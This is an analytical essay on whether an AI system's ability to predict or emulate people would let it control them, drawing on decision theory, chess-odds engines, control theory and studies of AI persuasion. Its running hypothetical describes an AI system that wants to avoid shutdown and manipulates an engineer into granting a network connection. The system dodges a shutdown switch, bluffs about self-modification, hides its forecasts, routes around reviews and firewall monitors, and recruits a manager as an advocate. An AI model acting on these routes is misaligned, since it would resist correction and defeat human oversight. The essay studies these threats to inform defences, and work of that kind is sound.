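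Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies that a defender of causal decision theory might make. One is that nobody could predict such a buyer, but the matching-pennies machines at Bell Labs needed only simple patterns to beat people more often than not, and a deterministic program has no defence against a seller who has its source code. Another is that the offer is too artificial to matter, but a seller who could set it up would have a financial reason to do so. The defender might also accept the $0.20 loss and say that people often see a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem there is a reason for the change, because the agent can no longer influence the boxes once the predictor has made its prediction, but nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday.

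Another reply is to repair the theory. A buyer who sticks to the policy he would have chosen on Monday refuses to pay the $0.20, but he still buys a box when there is only one offer. A buyer who considers several possible sets of probabilities and judges each box by the worst of them declines both, as does a buyer who follows evidential decision theory.

The seller profits only because this buyer ignores what he could infer about the boxes from his choice. Her skill at prediction would earn her nothing from a buyer who asked how earlier buyers had fared and walked away.

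### Death in Damascus

In a problem by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a traveller meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted which city he will be in and will be waiting there. If such predictions are right 75% of the time, the traveller has a 25% chance of surviving whichever city he chooses. If he tosses a coin to decide, and Death can't predict the toss, his chance rises to 50%. The coin helps even more if Death predicts his choices perfectly, because without it he would certainly die.

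A traveller who follows causal decision theory would see no reason to pay for the coin. Whatever he believes about where Death is waiting, one city seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival, and the coin offers exactly 50%. He also can't settle on a city, because deciding on Aleppo is evidence that Death is there, which makes Damascus look better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their offer resembles this problem, and a coin can help their buyer too. At least one box contains money, so if he chooses by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, he gets $3 at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. But if the seller can see whether he tosses a coin, she can empty both boxes whenever he does. He then has no reason to toss it, so he goes back to choosing for himself and loses money as before.

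### When a forecast helps the forecaster

When two sides have exactly opposed interests, predicting the opponent's plan can't hurt. Whatever plan the opponent commits to, even a mixed strategy, the predictor can choose a reply that keeps the opponent's average winnings at or below the value of the game. If the engineer's company and the AI system want opposite things for the internet connection and care about nothing else, foreseeing what the engineer will do can help the system but can't hurt it.

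Suppose the system wants to keep running and the company earns money from its work, so both would lose from a shutdown. The company could install a switch that shuts the system down automatically if it asks for a connection. A system that foresees the shutdown has a good reason not to ask, provided nobody can disable the switch. But if the managers can disable it, the system may foresee that they would do so to save their income, and ask anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that people can't commit themselves to arbitrary courses of action, so the company would do better to rely on hardware, or on an outsider who loses nothing from a shutdown, than on its managers' resolve.

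The company also has to act first. A system that foresaw the plan could alter its own code so that it would ask for a connection even if this led to its shutdown, and then tell the company. If the company believed this, it might decide that the switch wasn't worth installing. But people who can't read the system's code can't check whether it has made the change. If they assume that it is bluffing and install the switch, the system's commitment will lead to its shutdown. If the system keeps its forecasts secret, the company may never think of the switch.

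## Why prediction does not by itself give control

A chess player who can predict her opponent's every move will still lose if he has a forced win and knows how to carry it out, because none of her replies is good enough. The emulation argument therefore needs its fourth premise, that a winning reply exists and the system can carry it out.

### Positions with no winning reply

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel imagines playing chess against a superintelligence a hundred times smarter than people at every task. With equal pieces, even the best human could hope for no more than a draw. But if the superintelligence had only its king and pawns, Hoel, who isn't a practised player, would expect to win easily by trading off its pawns.

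Hoel thinks that starting positions matter even more in complicated games. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, he guesses that starting 30 seconds late would make a superintelligence lose consistently to great human players, though nobody has measured this. The superintelligence might think a hundred times faster than they do, but its factories wouldn't build any faster. He compares conquering the world to a game of StarCraft in which the superintelligence starts with a single drone and human bases cover the whole map.

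A perfect copy of the opponent could rescue some of these positions. A king and pawns lose against good play, but people don't always play well. With a copy of Hoel, the superintelligence could try thousands of lines to find one where he gives away his queen or accidentally stalemates it, which is a draw. That line would work against him even though it would fail against a better player. If he played soundly in every line, the copy would show only how the game would end. So whether a winning reply exists depends on how many mistakes the more capable side needs and how many the less capable side can be led into.

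Hoel's examples show that some positions are unwinnable at any level of intelligence. Whether an AI system would be in one depends on what it starts with. One of his readers replied that people may hand over their decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better. People would then be in the unwinnable position, like a chess player with only a king and pawns.

### What skill is worth in pieces

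Chess players have a measure of skill, the Elo rating, that turns the gap between two players into a forecast of their results. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A gap of 400 points gives 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 points gives 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, describes a contest with the chess engine Stockfish 14. On this scale, the engine was rated about 3,549 and titotal about 1,100, which gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning. titotal then removed some of the engine's pieces, which changed the results even though the gap in chess ability stayed the same. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen and about half without its two bishops. Without a rook, it won almost every game,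 and titotal needed about 50 games to beat it once.

With the extra queen, titotal tried to avoid obvious blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal started with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides traded all their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%. Stockfish would also have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

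An advantage is worth less to someone who can't use it. Chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master, the title below grandmaster. Kaufman, rated about 2,400, breaks even against students rated about 1,800 when he plays without one of his knights, so the knight is worth about 600 points to them. It might be worth 50 to an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident within a few moves.

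### Engines built to exploit human mistakes

Stockfish plays as if its opponent will always find the best move. This is a poor assumption for an engine that starts a piece down and can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Volunteers have adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, for this kind of game, called odds chess. By December 2025 its odds versions had played over a million games on the website Lichess.

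The results in the table come from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024), and *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). The first number under "human's time" is the time for the whole game, and the second is the extra time for each move. The engine plays fast whatever the time limit.

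| Engine starts without | Human's time | Human opponents | Engine's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 |
| A knight | 10 min + 3 s | Joel Benjamin | 62, 14, 1 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | Players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 |

Nakamura's single win was unusual. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without winning any. Kaufman reported in early 2025 that nobody had beaten the latest version at knight odds in nearly a thousand games of bullet chess, where a player typically has about a minute for the whole game.

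People do much better with more time. In January 2025 Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight more games at knight odds, with an hour for each game and 30 seconds for each move. He won that match, according to the same discussion, after losing 62 of his 77 faster games. The games at rook odds give a rough measure of the effect of time. In Jerusalem the engine scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that is 155 points above its opponents' average, a rating of 2,321. The same calculation for the fast games gives 2,909. The opponents were different people, but the difference of nearly 600 points is too large to be mostly luck.

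The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, with 90 minutes, a player rated about 2,400 would be evenly matched with the engine playing without a rook, and one rated about 2,600 with the engine playing without a knight. Kaufman thought a rook would be a fair handicap against Nakamura with three minutes, and a knight with ten.

Extra time helps mainly because the side with more pieces doesn't need brilliant moves. Benjamin told Kaufman that he would do no worse with an hour than with 90 minutes, because when many moves win, a player just has to make sure he hasn't overlooked anything. That still takes great care. In Jerusalem, every human who beat the engine when it played without a rook scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some lost with 92%.

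An engine can stay ahead even with a bigger handicap when the games are short. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for beating a version that gives up its queen in return for one knight. Strong titled players played it in more than 400 games, with three minutes each plus one second per move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won more games than he lost, by 20 to 14. The human wins took more than 70 moves on average, which leaves little time per move.

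The engine's success comes partly from training on human play. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary Leela network, adjusted to take more risks, at knight odds. In December, Awonder Liang, who was rated almost the same as Navara, lost to a network trained specially for odds games. In the games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Navara won four, drew one and lost one, and Liang drew four and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The human score fell from 75% to 20%, as if the engine had improved by about 430 Elo points, though 16 games are too few for a precise figure.

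The network described in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) learned from games against an engine that imitated strong human players. It learned which positions people handle badly, and these may not be the best positions by normal standards. The grandmaster Sadler observes that at odds, finding the best move matters much less than keeping the position tense. The engine giving odds often has to give up another pawn or two to keep it tense.

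Looking further ahead can even make the engine play worse. Kaufman (2025) says that a deeper search rates every move as hopeless, so the engine chooses the one that would last longest against Stockfish rather than one a human might answer wrongly. Its operators therefore limited it to 20,000 positions per move at knight odds and only 800 at queen odds. When Benjamin, with an hour on his clock, did well on the first day of their match, they raised the limit to 30,000, and the engine finished one ahead over the remaining games. Kaufman acknowledges that this may have been luck.

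These engines predict without emulating anyone. They play without information about who the opponent is or how much time he has left. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results from ordinary users, suggests that a bot could also study a player's past games and learn his particular mistakes. It says that play could probably be improved, but not by a huge amount.

The chess results support the weak version of the emulation argument better than the strong one. General knowledge of human error greatly helps a stronger player, especially against people in a hurry. With enough time, good players can still hold on to an advantage they know how to use. If the AI system tells the engineer that it needs her approval in three minutes or the data will be lost, it is putting her under the same time pressure as a player in a fast game, and she would be wise to take the afternoon to decide.

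Nobody knows what advantage outside chess would be equivalent to a queen. titotal points out that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, which favour the more intelligent side. But titotal also notes that the difference in resources could be much larger than a queen if people discover a hostile AI system early, while it still depends on them for electricity.

### Too few responses

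In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general reason why foresight can fail, which he called the law of requisite variety.

Suppose your opponent sets the hour hand of a clock to any of the 12 hours. You see where it is, and you may leave it alone, move it forward four hours or move it forward eight. You want it to finish at 12. You can do this if it starts at 12, 4 or 8, but if it starts at 1, you can only make it finish at 1, 5 or 9. Wherever it starts, you can make sure it finishes at one of 12, 1, 2 or 3, but you can't guarantee a smaller set of hours.

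No cleverer plan would leave fewer than four outcomes. You have only three possible responses for 12 starting positions, so you must use at least one of them for four positions or more. The same turn takes four different hours to four different hours. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least

D / R

different outcomes, as long as a given response never leads from two different disturbances to the same outcome.

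You have perfect information in this game, which is better than any forecast, and it does help. If the hand started at a random hour, you would get it to 12 one time in twelve without seeing it, and one time in four if you could see it. But an opponent who wants to stop you will set it to 1 every time, and you will lose even though you can see where it is. To be sure of reaching 12, you would need 12 different turns.

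Similarly, trading pieces works against a chess engine because it leaves the engine fewer possible responses. A commenter under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, eventually beat the bot when it started without its bishops and knights. Late in such a game, the bot has so few moves left that even a beginner can check that each one is harmless.

The law doesn't apply if one response works against everything. If the clock had a peg at 12, you could push the hand forward until it hit the peg, without looking at it first. Similarly, a company may have a dozen methods of shutting down an AI system in its data centre, but a system that already runs on computers elsewhere would keep running whichever one the company used. A more capable system may well be better at finding such responses, but finding them is a separate ability from predicting which method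 the company will use, and it makes that prediction unnecessary.

### A model is not enough

People sometimes cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", as proof that prediction and control go together. Their "regulator" is anything that responds to a system so as to keep the outcome as steady as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response when the system is in the same state. Their "model" is a rule that assigns a response to each state.

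This is a very weak kind of model. A thermostat that switches on the heating below 19 degrees follows such a rule, but it has no representation of the room. In 2021 John Wentworth proposed a stronger version, in which the regulator sees only partial data about the system, has to store a summary of them, and is later given one of many possible goals. If the goals are varied enough, the summary has to contain everything the data reveal about the system's state, as a probability for each possible state. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a related result for simpler machinery in 1976. A controller can keep cancelling a disturbance even when the details of the machine change only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. To hold a ship steady against regular waves, for instance, it needs a component that can oscillate at the frequency of the waves.

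All these theorems show that successful control implies a model. The emulation argument needs the converse, that a good enough model gives control, which is false. Astronomers can model the Moon's orbit well enough to predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but they can't prevent one. The theorems do imply that a system able to steer people towards many different goals would need to know a lot about those people. But that knowledge could consist of probabilities about the things that matter for those goals, which is far less than a copy of anyone's brain.

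The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd put a number on what knowledge can contribute. They measured uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A hand that may be at any of 12 hours with equal probability has log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits of uncertainty. In 2000 they proved that

uncertainty removed ≤ the most that a blind action can remove + information gathered.

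A blind action is one chosen without looking at the system's state.

On the clock without a peg, turning the hand blindly removes no uncertainty, because every hour is still equally likely afterwards. Now suppose you can turn the hand by any amount but see only whether it is in the left or right half of the dial, which gives you one bit of information. If you move the hand six hours whenever it is on the left, it always finishes in one of the six positions on the right. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, exactly one bit less than before. According to the theorem, nobody with the same information could remove more uncertainty.

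The formula gives only an upper limit. In Ashby's version of the game, you see the exact hour, which gives you all 3.58 bits, but your three turns let you remove only 1.58 of them. Better information about the engineer raises the limit on what a system could do, but the system may have no way to use that information. If the clock has a peg at 12 that stops the hand, pushing the hand without seeing the hour removes all the uncertainty, so knowing the hour doesn't help.

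### Steering what you cannot predict

The peg example suggests that control may be possible even where prediction is not, which is a serious objection to taking comfort in unpredictability. A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* wrote that people handle the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to cope with whatever comes. Another commenter suggested that a well-designed AI system, if asked to solve a problem, would look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

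One method is closed-loop control, which means repeatedly observing the result and correcting it rather than acting once on a forecast. Someone balancing a broom on her palm can't predict which way it will lean ten seconds from now, but she can keep it upright by watching the top and moving her hand under it.

Repeated correction can control even chaotic systems such as Heninger's pinball table, where an error in the ball's path grows about fivefold with each bounce. A perfectly aimed ball would bounce back and forth between two disks on the same line forever. If it starts a tenth of a millimetre off the line, it is half a millimetre off after one bounce and 12.5 millimetres off after three. After the fourth it would be more than six centimetres off, but the disks have a radius of only two centimetres, so the ball misses. If a machine checks the ball after every bounce and nudges it back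 to within a tenth of a millimetre of the line, the error never grows beyond half a millimetre, and the ball stays close to the line for as long as the machine keeps working.

Forecasting and steering need the same amount of information in this case, but at different times. The error grows fivefold at every bounce, which uses up log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. To forecast 100 bounces, you would need all 232 bits before the first bounce. They would have to come from a single measurement with an error about 10^70 times smaller than the error you could accept at the end, and no physical measurement could be that precise. A machine that corrects the ball as it goes needs only a little over two bits per bounce.

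In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into a general method. A chaotic system typically has many regular cycles that it could follow if nothing disturbed it. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to the desired cycle, then make a small adjustment each time it starts to leave. Other researchers soon used it to steady a magnetic ribbon that had been swaying chaotically. In 1994 Steven Schiff and colleagues used a related technique to make bursts of activity in slices of rat brain more regular. That experiment needed electrodes in the tissue, so it is very different from steering a person by talking to her.

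Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* therefore described chaotic systems as "steerable systems". In the early 1980s, NASA took advantage of this and used very little fuel to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet. The gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun made the spacecraft's path very sensitive to small changes, and the flight controllers could keep measuring and correcting it.

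Some kinds of control need no observation at all. A rigid pendulum normally falls over if you stand it upright. If its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it stays upright, and after a small push it swings back. Averaged over each vibration, the shaking pulls the rod into line with the direction of movement, and when this pull is stronger than gravity the upright position is stable. For a weight at the end of a light rod of length l, this happens when

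a²ω² > 2gl,

where a is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a ten-centimetre rod and a pivot that moves one centimetre each way, about 23 vibrations per second are enough. The motor doesn't need to know which way the pendulum is leaning.

An AI system might influence an engineer by talking to her every day, noticing how she reacts and adjusting what it says. It might also make her decision irrelevant. If she refuses to give it a connection, for example, it could get one through another department. Neither method requires a copy of her, so showing that people are unpredictable doesn't show that they are safe. Emulation is at most one of several routes to control.

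### Opponents who correct in turn

Steering by correction requires continued access. If you keep a bouncing ball on course by nudging it, it leaves that course within a few bounces once you stop. Several commenters under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made this point against the idea of steerable systems. One concluded that if an AI system can't push someone into a lasting new state of mind and so has to keep intervening, a retreat in the countryside would be enough to clear her mind of its influence.

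Unlike a pinball, some targets can also resist intervention. The same discussion includes the argument that a small intervention may fail when the target contains active controllers with tighter feedback loops, which notice and respond to changes sooner. Such controllers can cancel an intervention with much less intelligence than it took to plan it.

A simple model shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that each daily conversation with the system raises the engineer's trust in it by one point, and that she will approve the connection at 20 points. Without any interference, she approves it after 20 days. Now let a colleague review the conversations once a week and talk her out of half of the trust she has gained so far. After some weeks, her trust settles into a cycle, rising to

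7 / (1 − 1/2) = 14

points just before each review and falling to 7 just after. She never reaches 20. If the colleague reviews the conversations only every 30 days, she reaches 20 before the first review. The colleague doesn't have to predict what the system will say, or even understand why it worked. He only has to notice that her opinion has changed and ask her for her reasons.

A program can sometimes correct an AI system's actions without predicting them. For example, if a system gains access to a company's network and changes the firewall settings, a short program that compares the settings with an approved list every minute can change them back. This fails if the system can switch off the program, alter the approved list, or do the damage within a minute. These weaknesses matter because an AI system may act much faster than the people and programs that are supposed to correct it.

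The commenter who raised the point about active controllers added that such controllers can also make some decisions at random, which makes it harder for small interventions to add up. For example, the engineer's company could choose review dates at random, so that the system can't improve its behaviour just before each review.

The same commenter described one way around these obstacles. An intervention can last if it creates something that repairs itself and keeps working towards the original goal. For example, the system might convince the engineer's manager that the connection is a good idea, and the manager might then argue for it at every meeting and answer each new objection. The system would no longer need access to anyone, and reviewing its conversations with the engineer would not stop the manager.

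## How well AI systems predict and influence people and other models

The chess engines that win at odds exploit mistakes that people in general make. Predicting the exact move a person will play is a different task. Chess is a good place to measure how well a system does this, because websites have recorded billions of human games along with the players' ratings.

### Playing well and predicting well

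In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often chess engines choose the move a human played. They used Lichess games between players of similar strength, in nine groups rated from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions per group. They left out openings, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves, depending on how deeply it searched and which players it was predicting. The best version of Leela matched 46%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, a set of networks similar in design to Leela's. They trained Maia on human games to predict the move a person would play, instead of training it through self-play to find the move most likely to win, as Leela was. The best Maia network matched almost 53% of moves, and each network was most accurate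 for players rated close to those in its training games.

Maia plays chess far worse than Stockfish but predicts human moves better. Making Maia search ahead, which strengthens engines, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Stockfish predicted human moves slightly better at its deepest search settings than at most shallow ones, but the three deepest versions were almost equally accurate despite large differences in playing strength.

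Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare Maia's successors on a single set of 884,049 positions from fast online games.

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Original Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% |
| Allie, the previous record holder | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% |

The largest Maia-3 is about sixteen times the size of the smallest but only 1.7 points more accurate, and its 57.1% accuracy is well below what a copy of the player would achieve. If the predictions were independent, the chance of getting ten moves in a row right would be 0.571^10, or about 0.4%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because Maia-3 receives only the recent positions and the players' ratings, and two players with the same rating may choose different moves. Monroe and colleagues cite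 earlier work that improved predictions of individual players by training on those players' past games.

The same network design can help with both playing chess well and predicting human moves, and the training data determine which one the network learns. A network with the same design as Maia-3, trained on engine games, made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. A system with superhuman skill at some other task might likewise need records of human behaviour before it could predict the people it was competing with. Copying an expert's behaviour also doesn't guarantee the expert's results. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a trader whose profits depend on information that the model never sees.

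### Groups of people

A forecast can be accurate for a group but poor for its individual members. Suppose 60% of engineers refuse a certain request. A forecast of 60% is exactly right for the group, but for someone with no other information, the best guess about each engineer is that they will refuse, and that guess is wrong for 40% of them.

AI systems are now good at predicting how groups of people answer surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares simulated survey answers with real ones. It measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two sets of percentages to match. On new questions, the error was 3.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. On opinion surveys, Opus 5 also got the direction of differences between groups right 83% of the time and Opus 5.5 did so 81% of the time, compared with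 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

Simulated survey respondents can match the real percentages for each question but combine answers in unrealistic ways. A simulation could include the right number of churchgoers and the right number of people who consider religion unimportant, but make them the same people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For each real respondent, they found the simulated one with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They compared these distances with those between real respondents and their closest real matches. A score of 1 means that the simulated people resemble the real ones as closely as another sample of real people would, and a higher score means that they resemble them less.

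Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, where lower is better. All six did worse than a simple program that picked each answer at random in the right proportions, which scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. The comparison favours the program, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they tested it on. Most of the six models were also small. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, but no model in any setting beat a second program that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions.

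### One person at a time

The emulation argument is about individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played games for real money. They repeated both two weeks later. A language model read the information about each person and tried to answer as that person would.

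The first version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this meant the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as often as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later, not that the simulations were right 85% of the time. A 2026 revision of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the plain percentages.

| Basis for predicting a person's survey answer | Accuracy |
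|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

People's inconsistency limits how accurate any forecast can be, but the limit isn't exactly 79.5%. Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p and the other answer with probability 1 − p, independently each time. She then agrees with herself with probability

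p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.795 when p is about 0.884. A forecaster who knew her usual answer would be right 88% of the time, more often than someone who relied on what she had said two weeks before. A perfect copy of her present state might do even better, because it would include whatever made her depart from her usual answer.

The interviews didn't help predict choices in the games, which included deciding how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey data and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices changed by 0.21 over the two weeks. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that would earn them the most. The engineer's decision about the connection is more like a game for money than a survey question in that it has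 consequences for her.

A harder test used "digital twins", language models that are each given many of one person's earlier answers. Twins from the public collection Twin-2K-500 did well at first, with an accuracy of about 72%, or 88% of the participants' own consistency, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). But these figures don't show how much the personal data contributed. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share a particular article. They compared twins that had a person's answers to more than 500 questions with models that had much less information.

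| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy. The full file did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

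Park and colleagues' revision found that personal data helped much more. Their best simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation that knew nothing about anyone 64% of the time, whereas simulations based on demographics were closer to the generic simulation than to the person. The studies' results may differ because they used different models, but the questions they asked probably matter too. Someone who has talked for two hours about her family, faith and work has revealed a lot about how she will answer a survey on those subjects. Her answers to 500 questions may reveal less about how she will react to something new. If the engineer has refused every familiar request, the system would have to send her a new kind of message.

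Another approach is to train a single model on the behaviour of many people. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model trained on over 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than models that psychologists designed for the task. Critics doubted that it worked the way a mind does. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions so that the right response was always the same letter, and found that Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original task.

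These criticisms matter more for psychology than for the emulation argument, since a system could exploit accurate forecasts without an explanation of why they were right. But they suggest that Centaur's forecasts could fail in situations unlike the experiments it was trained on. *Synthetic Personalities* also describes work with Psych-201, a test of how closely models match human behaviour. In that work, training a raw language model to be a useful assistant made its behaviour less like people's. As in chess, making a model better at its job can make it worse at predicting people. Telling an assistant to play a particular person didn't improve its predictions of individuals.

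Even the better survey results would give a system little help in choosing a message for the engineer. Suppose again that ten of its 1,000 candidate messages would work, and that it judges each one correctly 72.8% of the time. It would pass 7.3 of the ten good messages on average, but also 269 of the 990 useless ones. A message that passed would work with probability

7.3 / (7.3 + 269) ≈ 2.6%,

compared with 1% for a blind guess. Survey accuracy may be a poor guide to accuracy on messages, but it would take a very large improvement to reach the 99.9% needed for near-certainty.

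### Models that predict other models

AI systems should be easier to predict than people, since anyone with a model's files can run it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the predictor knows the model only from its behaviour. They trained a model to answer hypothetical questions about itself, such as whether its answer to a certain prompt would be an even number. They also trained a stronger model to answer the same questions about the first model, and tested both on new prompts.

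Llama 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time. In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour through additional training that included no facts about the new behaviour. The model then predicted its new behaviour rather than its old behaviour. They concluded that the models had some access to facts about themselves that weren't in the training examples. However, the models could predict themselves well only on simple tasks and failed on more complex ones.

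Later studies reached different conclusions about how general this advantage is. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They found that a model's reports about its own knowledge of language matched its behaviour no better than they matched the behaviour of a closely related model. Later that year, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain the computations inside a model. They found that a model usually explained its own computations better than another model could, even when the other model was much more capable.

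Greater capability doesn't seem to make up for an outsider's lack of access to a system's files. This fits the limits, described earlier, on what behaviour alone can reveal about an agent. It also suggests that two AI systems could remain fairly unpredictable to each other if their developers keep their files secret.

### Persuasion without a copy

The engineer's case closely resembles the AI-box experiment, a role-play that Yudkowsky began in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer, and the gatekeeper was a volunteer who was sure that nothing could persuade them to release it. They talked by text for at least two hours. The first two gatekeepers both let him out. Yudkowsky later reported three more games with money at stake, winning one and losing two.

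These games are weak evidence. There were only five, and Yudkowsky didn't publish the transcripts, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would have worked outside a role-play. The gatekeepers also volunteered, and people who do that may be unusually open to the game's arguments. Even if the evidence were stronger, Yudkowsky's wins would suggest only that a persuader may not need a copy of the other person's brain, because he didn't have one.

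*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides much better evidence, from four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion, compared with a neutral chat on another topic, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

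| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the condition shown in the last row, they also practised against the AI system and saw what it would have said in their place. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

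The engineer might be harder to persuade than a paid volunteer with nothing at stake. But AI systems can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI system raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated, so whether the engineer approves the connection might not depend on whether she changes her mind about it.

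Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from chance. This is reassuring for politics, where a campaign has to keep its supporters until election day, but less so for a decision like the engineer's, because she only has to agree long enough to approve the connection.

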